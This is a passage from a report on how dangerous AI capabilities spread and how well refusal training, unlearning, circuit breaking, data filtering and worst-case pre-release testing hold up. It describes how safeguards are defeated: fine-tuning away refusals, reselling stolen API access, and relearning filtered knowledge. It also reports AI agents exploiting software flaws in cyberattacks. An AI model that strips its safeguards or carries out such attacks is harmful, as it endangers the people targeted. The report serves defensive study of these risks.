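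Even paid access can be very cheap. The reseller CloseRouter offered GLM models for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% less than the official price of $1.12. That price does not prove the access was stolen, because GLM models are open-weight and anyone can run them on their own servers. But a reseller of a closed model must get its access through an account.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), written by three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and published by the agency on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that security professionals had written to test their own defences, which directs AI agents to search a target's internet-facing systems and try one weakness after another. The officials said attackers could now work quickly and cheaply by combining this software with "cheap,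 capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The statement groups open models with resellers, so it does not show how many attackers relied on each.

The attacks caused anything from outages to compromised systems, though they exploited weaknesses that were already known. The NCSC officials wrote that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Current tools also generate a lot of detectable activity, but future ones may generate less. The main change is that attackers can hand over more of the work. Johnson reports that at a security conference in November, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given only rudimentary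 instructions, found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

Measures built into the original model still work fully when access is resold, because the buyer is using that model on the developer's own or licensed servers. If the developer left dangerous material out of the training data, the buyer can't get it from the model. The trained refusals and request filters also stay in place. Pogorelec writes that MONST3R-AI gets round the models' safety training, but a stolen key can't do this by itself, so a buyer still has to defeat the refusals as a legitimate customer would.

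Resale mainly defeats checks on who the customer is. Banning a stolen key inconveniences its owner, while the thief switches to another key. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with replacements ready when Anthropic banned some. Resale is a particular problem for developers that place fewer restrictions on verified security researchers, because those researchers' accounts are worth more to a criminal.

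Bans still stop some misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Cloud companies can also close accounts, and businesses can limit the damage by searching for leaked keys and capping spending.

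### Fine-tuning sold as a service

Fine-tuning through a developer's service gives most customers a convenient way to teach a closed model their invoice format or their support staff's tone.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using the company's own fine-tuning service. The altered model complied with almost any harmful request. Developers have since added checks, but the covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 showed that checks on training data can miss an attack.

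The developer can also run its safety tests on the altered model before the customer receives it, screen every later request and answer, and withdraw the model if it notices misuse. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training helps too, because the customer would have to obtain and supply it. The developer can therefore sell fine-tuning and keep some control, as long as it treats each altered model as a new one and doesn't assume that it still refuses what the original refused.

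### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything they could with published weights, including run the model privately and retrain it. The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already copied them.

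In March a team at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In the team's early comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. Stanford had Meta's permission to use LLaMA, but after the weights leaked, anyone could try the same kind of distillation.

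If a thief keeps stolen weights secret, fewer people gain the capability than if the thief publishes them. But those people may work for a government or a well-organised criminal group, and the developer may never find out that they have it.

Weights are harder to protect than most valuable files because the model has to be running for customers to use it, and each cloud company that hosts it needs a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It also defines five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand the most capable governments.

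Some defences against theft rely on the size of the weights. At one byte per weight, the weights of a model the size of GLM-5.3 take up about 753 gigabytes. A thief copying them at 10 megabytes a second would need about 21 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take 87 days, and security staff would have far longer to notice it. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its measures included limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to approve certain access. It did not claim that these measures would stop the most capable state attackers.

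In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the technology for weight security as "medium", meaning that real-world use still requires significant effort. They rate the technology for models that run only on particular chips, and for models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous abilities, as "low", which they define as lacking a working prototype. Developers therefore can't yet count on stolen weights being useless to the thief.

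As with published weights, the thief can easily remove the trained refusals and run the model without the developer's filters. The model still lacks material it never learned, so filtering the training data remains useful unless the thief can add that material later.

### Independent rediscovery

Even perfect security would not keep a capability with its first developer forever, because researchers publish methods and employees take their experience to new jobs. Trade secret law can stop employees from taking confidential documents to a competitor, but they will still remember which approaches worked. California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Other companies also learn from a successful model that a difficult problem is worth spending money on.

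Better training methods also make it cheaper to follow the leading developers. Huang told reporters that a technique Moonshot used for K3 gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as older methods get from 40 trillion, which halves the training cost. This is Moonshot's own figure, but if it is right, other companies that get the method can save as well.

Pilz, Heim and Brown examine this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so each dollar buys more performance over time. This produces what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, where more organisations can afford to train a model to a given level, and a performance effect, where each organisation can train a better model with the same money.

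Suppose $1 million buys one unit of useful training today, a dangerous capability requires 100 units, efficiency doubles every year, and budgets stay the same.

| Training budget | Number of companies | Units each can buy today | Units each can buy in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 1 | 400 | 1,600 |
| $100 million | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| $25 million | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Today five companies can reach the dangerous capability, and in two years all 25 can. This is the access effect. By then the richest company has gone from 400 units to 1,600, still 16 times as many as the smallest companies, and may have discovered capabilities that nobody else can reach yet. This is the performance effect.

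If budgets stay fixed, a smaller company reaches the leader's present level after a delay of T × log₂(L/F), where T is the time efficiency takes to double, L is the leader's budget and F is the follower's. The $100 million companies are two years behind, and the $25 million companies are four years behind. Real delays also depend on whether the leader spends more each year, how well it keeps its methods secret, and whether followers can get enough chips. Pukar Hamal, the head of the software company SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China lacks the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Distillation can shorten the delay, because a follower can learn from the answers of the leader's model before it could afford to develop the same skill alone.

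Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers that spend the most will usually discover new dangerous capabilities first, so those developers should test for such capabilities and share what they find. Their lead can also give defenders time to fix software before the capability spreads, though it helps much less against biological weapons.

Safeguards in one company's model do not affect a second company that develops the same capability independently. The second company starts with its own data and weights, so its model receives neither the refusals nor the gaps in knowledge that the first company created. According to Axios, the Chinese company 360 Technology announced in June 2026 that it had developed its own version of Anthropic's Mythos. If 360 did so independently, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos did not affect what the new model could do or who could use it.

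One developer's restraint also leaves its competitors free to go further. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. But DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own figures, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Someone who wanted the more capable attack tool could choose DeepSeek's model. Only measures that also cover competitors, such as common rules or limits on computing, can prevent this.

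The table shows how far each measure taken by the original developer helps on each route.

| Route | Leaving dangerous material out of training | Training the model to refuse | Filtering requests and checking accounts | Securing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Partly: the missing knowledge can't pass, but general skills can | Partly: blocks some harmful answers, but the student may not learn to refuse | Can slow the collection of outputs, but can't affect the finished student | No effect |
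| Resold access | Yes | Yes, as well as for any other user | Filters still work, but resellers can replace banned accounts | No effect |
| Fine-tuning service | Yes, unless the customer supplies the material | Weakly: fine-tuning can undo it | Yes, if the developer also checks the altered model | Keeps the altered model under the developer's control |
| Theft or leak | Yes, unless the new holder adds the material | Weakly: the new holder can remove it | No effect once the weights are outside | Yes, if it prevents the theft |
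| Independent rediscovery | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

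## Changing what the model learns, before anyone else receives it

Training a finished model to refuse leaves the capability in its weights, and people who later modify the model can bring it back. A developer can instead leave the relevant material out of training so that the model never learns it. An attacker who wants such a model's help with a biological weapon first has to teach it that material, which takes suitable text, computing power and some expertise.

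### Safeguards added to a finished model

Most developers begin with refusal training. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for refusing when testers send such requests. A refusal then becomes the most likely reply. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and others, who described the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over capabilities the model already has. A small amount of further training on a related task can bring a hidden capability back.

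Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects text on the unwanted topic, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on questions about that topic but as well as before on everything else. A bad score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer retrieves it when asked. Briefly fine-tuning the model on some facts about the topic helps distinguish the two. If the model then also recalls other facts that weren't in the new text, it must have kept them.

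Circuit breaking is a form of unlearning that works on the model's internal signals. As a model reads a sentence, each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The developer adds some extra weights at several layers and trains them so that harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before, while text on the unwanted topic produces very different ones. If h stands for the activations in the original model and h′ for those in the altered one, training reduces, in simplified form,

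‖h′ − h‖² on harmless text + max(0, cos(h′, h)) on unwanted text.

The squared distance ‖h′ − h‖² is zero when the two lists are identical. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When they are at right angles, the later layers should no longer be able to use what the earlier layers computed. Researchers sometimes add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the activations to draw out the unwanted answers and train the model not to give them even then.

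Circuit breaking is good at stopping a model from answering, but it does not last long once people can change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same range for the best unlearning methods designed to resist tampering. At the speed of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps take about half an hour on two GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI.

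Like trained refusals, circuit breaking can fail after harmless fine-tuning. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the training data

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so a developer that wants to keep knowledge out of a model has to start there. Testing this properly means training models from scratch with and without the material. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford did this in 2025 with models of 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a mid-training stage with more instructions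 and specialist material.

To avoid measuring knowledge of real weapons, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about facts that are closely related to dangerous biology but fairly harmless in themselves. A model that cannot answer them probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, though the test does not measure that knowledge directly.

The filter has two stages. For the first, the researchers had another language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the topics they wanted to exclude. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage. Searching for words takes very little compute, but it can't distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a news report about vaccination.

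The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It processes only the documents that the keyword search has flagged and estimates how likely each one is to contain unwanted knowledge. Documents that score below a set threshold go back into the training data. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model did, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The computation the classifier needs depends on how much text it processes, so that percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text.

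The researchers compared two models trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and removed 4.96%. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for both filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

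### What the filtered models withstood

A model can easily beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

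The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice version, they showed less knowledge than the unfiltered model but somewhat more than models with circuit breaking, so filtering is not clearly the better safeguard for a model that nobody has altered. The researchers found no loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

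The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers attacked the models' weights by fine-tuning them on the excluded scientific documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No effect | Quickly undoes the safeguard |
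| Fine-tuning on text about the excluded topics | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Gives way more than ten times sooner |
| Putting a passage that contains the answer in the prompt | Succeeds | The model still fails to answer |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the passage | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The largest attack ran for ten thousand steps and took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $136 at a rental price of $4 per GPU per hour. Its 305 million tokens equal less than 0.06% of the model's training data. "Resistant" here therefore means resistant to attacks on a very small budget. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They add that their tests set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since somebody may find a better attack.

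They argue that filtering is valuable less because of the computing an attacker would need than because the attacker would have to find good text to teach the model from. Creating the WMDP questions and documents, which cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, cost more than $200,000, and assembling dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. This is plausible, but nobody yet knows how good the text has to be. Much of what a keyword list removes is published science, which a competent biologist could collect again without paying other experts. As with the removal of refusals, only one person has to do this work before sharing the result.

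### Where filtering failed

A model can use information it never learned if someone gives it that information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Many AI systems can now find such information by searching the web, and a person can also paste in a document.

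O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a passage could read it without a model, so the model adds little. That is true of a simple fact, but less convincing for a technical paper that a novice would not understand, because a model can explain the paper, apply it to a particular case and answer follow-up questions.

Models with circuit breaking did badly on the same questions even when given the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protects against more than either does alone, and it also made the models more resistant to some prompt attacks. But nothing the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage, and someone who has downloaded a model can do both.

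The researchers also tried teaching a model falsehoods, in addition to withholding information. They had Claude rewrite the excluded documents with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and mixed the results into mid-training. Adding the false documents worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the model's score on the biology questions. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the model guess, even though its facts were wrong.

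Filtering has worked much less well against bad behaviour than against unwanted facts. Two other groups removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from their training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small number of documents. Rudeness, or a readiness to go along with a harmful request, requires no particular knowledge, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere. A model may even need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it.

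### Larger models, finer filters and the price of relearning

The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, handled only text, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The evidence so far suggests that filtering has more effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, studied models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in the larger ones, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning computation than undoing other safeguards. But the largest open-weight models have trillions of weights, and this trend may not continue that far. A model of that size might learn more from the few dangerous documents that get past a filter, or work out missing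 facts from related ones.

Rathi and Radford's filter works on single tokens instead of whole documents. A history of the twentieth century might contain two paragraphs on a weapons programme. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole book, while a token filter can exclude the two paragraphs and let the model learn from the rest. The developer loses less harmless material this way, but somebody still has to decide which tokens are dangerous, and the same sentence can be harmless in one setting and useful to an attacker in another.

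*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further and pushes unwanted knowledge out during pretraining, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. Between the normal training steps, it inserts steps that raise −log p for medical text instead of lowering it, which makes the model worse at predicting such text. To make a model with a billion weights predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of such papers as after filtering alone. Larger models had a better tradeoff between protection and damage to other abilities.

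Even with a factor of 20 increase, the $136 attack would still cost under $3,000. The increase matters more if suitable text is scarce. Medical papers are plentiful, but someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of how to build a particular weapon may have only a few hundred relevant documents, and training on them repeatedly teaches the model less than training on new ones would.

Developers of biological models adopted filtering before anyone had measured how well its effects last. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability they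 had recovered.

Rathi and Radford say that a developer could train the excluded material back into a filtered model at reasonable cost, without retraining from scratch, whereas an adversary would still find this expensive. But some companies that modify models downstream, such as Cursor, have budgets closer to a developer's than to a lone attacker's. If such a company continues training at that scale on unfiltered web text, it could restore much of what the original developer removed, quite possibly by accident. Filtering therefore leaves a long-lasting gap in what later copies know, but large modifiers must also filter their own data to preserve it.

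### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI applied data filtering to a commercial model roughly 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it used substantially more post-training compute. Much of that compute went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds.

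Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier comments that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But Moonshot had given it security tasks to practise on, so the skill was not purely an accident of learning to program.

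Moonshot removed the security data at both stages for the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this version with one trained with the security data included. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, which runs on many of the world's servers. The model receives the program's source code, a runnable copy and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing while the program's built-in protections are on.

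| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal cancelled 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain. An attacker using the model will rarely notice the difference, because it still solves four in five of these tasks, even though the removal doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

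AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot wanted such capabilities to spread gradually so that defenders would have time to use them. The principle is clear, and the comparison with an untrimmed version is more than most developers have published. But the standard is relative, and Moonshot did not promise a harmless model. If closed models keep improving, the standard sets no limit on how dangerous open models can become, as long as they are released a little later.

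Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 8 December, AISI published the results of an outside test that used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to get from a first foothold to full control. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level Anthropic's most restricted models had set in June.

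*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small network named Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. That is too few attempts for the difference to be meaningful. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Neither model got through the hardest network, Zero Energy, though two newer OpenAI models had. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The networks had no staff defending them, so AISI cautions that the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

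K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to alter or trick it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that safeguards also failed to stop K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, from attempting exploits and attacks in an official evaluation. So in practice, removing training data was the main protection that came with K3.1 Pro's weights, and it left the model able to do what Anthropic lets only vetted organisations do with Mythos 5.

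AISI's test supports Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro does not lead the field, since the OpenAI models went further. The test can't show how much the filtering helped, because AISI did not report results for the untrimmed version. Moonshot's figures also don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. The model's size would make this somewhat harder. At one byte per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of K3, would fill the memory of about 20 of the GPUs that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks, and training it would take considerably more memory.

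### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

The two cases differ partly because of when the filtering happened. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Moonshot started from K3, so removing data from later stages could not remove what the model had already learned in pretraining. A fairer comparison would require training a large coding model without security material from the start, then trying to teach it that material.

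There are also reasons to expect a difference even then. Researchers discovered in a laboratory which mutation changed the behaviour of a particular virus, and a model that has never read the result can't easily deduce it. But an exploit for a newly found flaw isn't written down anywhere, so the model has to read the program, notice where its author made a wrong assumption, and work out what happens when that assumption fails. Programmers do the same to find ordinary bugs, so a developer that keeps coding data in the training set also keeps most of what an attacker needs.

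Moonshot's test also supplies the source code, so it resembles the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues asked with the relevant abstract attached, on which filtering failed too. Software attacks are often open-book in this way, because the attacker can give the model the program, its manual and any public description of the flaw.

A model can also practise hacking by itself. It can run an exploit on a computer, see immediately whether it worked, and try again thousands of times. This makes reinforcement learning effective, and it would help someone retrain a filtered model, since a computer can check the results without an expert. Feedback is slower in biology, where an experiment needs a laboratory, may take weeks, and can fail for reasons that aren't in the written protocol.

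The division between biological facts and hacking skill is imprecise. Attackers rely on remembered tricks for getting past particular protections, and losing these may account for some of the 9.5 points. Making a biological weapon also takes practical skill in planning and repairing experiments, which WMDP-Bio doesn't measure. A model with excellent general knowledge of biology might help with that even if it failed every WMDP-Bio question. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models, but notes that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. Until they do, a developer can't know in advance whether the documents it removes are the ones that produce the dangerous capability.

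### Who loses the missing knowledge

Filtering out knowledge of exploits makes a model less useful to defenders as well as attackers, because security teams use exploits to test their own systems. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations inspect old programs that seldom get a security review, and by its own figures, removing this knowledge made the model somewhat worse at this work.

Heavier filtering could also make software less safe. A programmer who asks for a login page usually doesn't mention security and expects the model to avoid well-known mistakes. A model that has never read about those mistakes may repeat them, and it can't warn the programmer about them. Moonshot avoided the worst of this by keeping general coding tasks, but this also left most of the hacking ability in place. For cybersecurity, a developer probably can't remove much more of the danger without making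 the model less useful.

In biology, the losses affect a smaller group. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and a keyword list that discards one document in twelve will discard plenty of ordinary medicine and public health. They found no measurable harm to abilities unrelated to biology, but a vaccine researcher would care about the knowledge closest to what the filter targets. Better classifiers and token filters can reduce the loss, but they can't eliminate it where the same facts are both dangerous and useful.

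A developer that keeps its weights private can reduce this problem by restoring the knowledge for people it trusts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting approved users connect a filtered model to a database of the excluded material. This works because the model can use what it reads in the prompt, the same ability that is a weakness in open-weight models. A developer could also train a second, unfiltered model for approved laboratories. Neither option gives a publisher of open weights the same control, because anyone who receives the database or the unfiltered model can pass it on.

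The same tools can remove knowledge for political reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI safety methods could serve censors, argues that keyword filters can erase particular facts or historical events and that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. It also warns that someone who filters a public dataset can influence every model trained on it without those models' developers knowing. Filtering's durability makes it attractive against weapons, but it would also make this censorship hard to reverse, since users can't restore a fact by rephrasing the question.

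If developers published what their filters remove, outsiders could check for such abuse, and a hospital or university would know which gaps to expect in a model it adopts. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering dangerous material, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. A full list of the excluded documents would help anyone who wanted to train a model on them, so O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept their filtered dataset private. A developer could still publish the categories it excludes, the share of documents it removes from each, and the effect on useful knowledge in the same field.

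## Testing a model and restricting access before release

Moonshot removed the security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, but when it tested the resulting model, the model still solved four in five of the hacking tasks. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a finished model before releasing it can still decide who gets to use the model.

### How a release decision works

The developer first decides what level of ability would call for stronger protection, then tests whether the model reaches it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the main methods as automated tests, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

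Next, the developer estimates what the model could do after other people modify it. It can then publish the weights, offer the model to everyone through an API, give access only to a vetted group, or keep the model to itself. It can widen access if the first users cause no serious trouble, or narrow it again if they do, provided it has not published the weights. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not have recalled.

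A test result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. A model that gives a novice little help might still save a trained virologist months of work. Zhang found that developers often leave the attacker undefined, and proposed that they specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

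Developers of open-weight models have usually tested the version they plan to publish, with its refusals in place. This can make a capable model look harmless, even though people who download it can remove the refusals. In worst-case testing, the developer tries to make the model as dangerous as someone with hostile intent could, then measures how dangerous it has become.

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

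The researchers first produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it on specialist biology material, letting it look things up with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking contests and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. It had already judged that o3 was below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats, or would add comparably to the danger of cyberattacks. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

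| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
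| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | No comparison |

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

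OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a release decision based on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training had not reached that level. The second was whether publishing the weights would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's scores, so OpenAI published the weights.

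Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. That makes OpenAI's answer about open models more convincing. But a rule that allows any release only slightly more capable than the last would let open models reach a dangerous level in small steps. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well. Models were already close to a dangerous level in biology, where OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability.

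The study also tested OpenAI's data filtering. The company had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without halving the data. Halving is much weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results are compatible. Without the test, OpenAI might have assumed that its filter had made gpt-oss safer than it was.

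*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had worst-case fine-tuning tests reported before release.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate it from two measurements. Accuracy, a, is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a test of potentially dangerous knowledge. Compliance, c, is the share of openly harmful requests it agrees to answer. They multiply the two to get what they call effective dangerous capability, so

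safety gap = (a × c without safeguards) − (a × c with safeguards).

The Llama 3 models tested had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while those with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. The gap between the two versions of a model can be calculated by multiplying its accuracy by the rise in compliance. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.90) and about 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90).

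A developer that tests only the original models would miss this growth, because nearly all of them score below 0.05 whatever their size. The exact scores are less informative, since a model that knew no biology but answered every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing among four options. The measure is therefore better for comparing versions of a model than for judging how much harm a model could do.

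In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend that developers estimate the safety gap before training starts, since a larger model will probably have a larger gap. The developer would then choose the model's size, and how much to invest in safety training, based on what the model could do without safeguards.

Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to run worst-case tests and let auditors examine the weights before a model is released. The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards or maliciously retrains it, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. The zones have no numerical boundaries, so a developer that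 wants to publish has some freedom to decide that its model is green.

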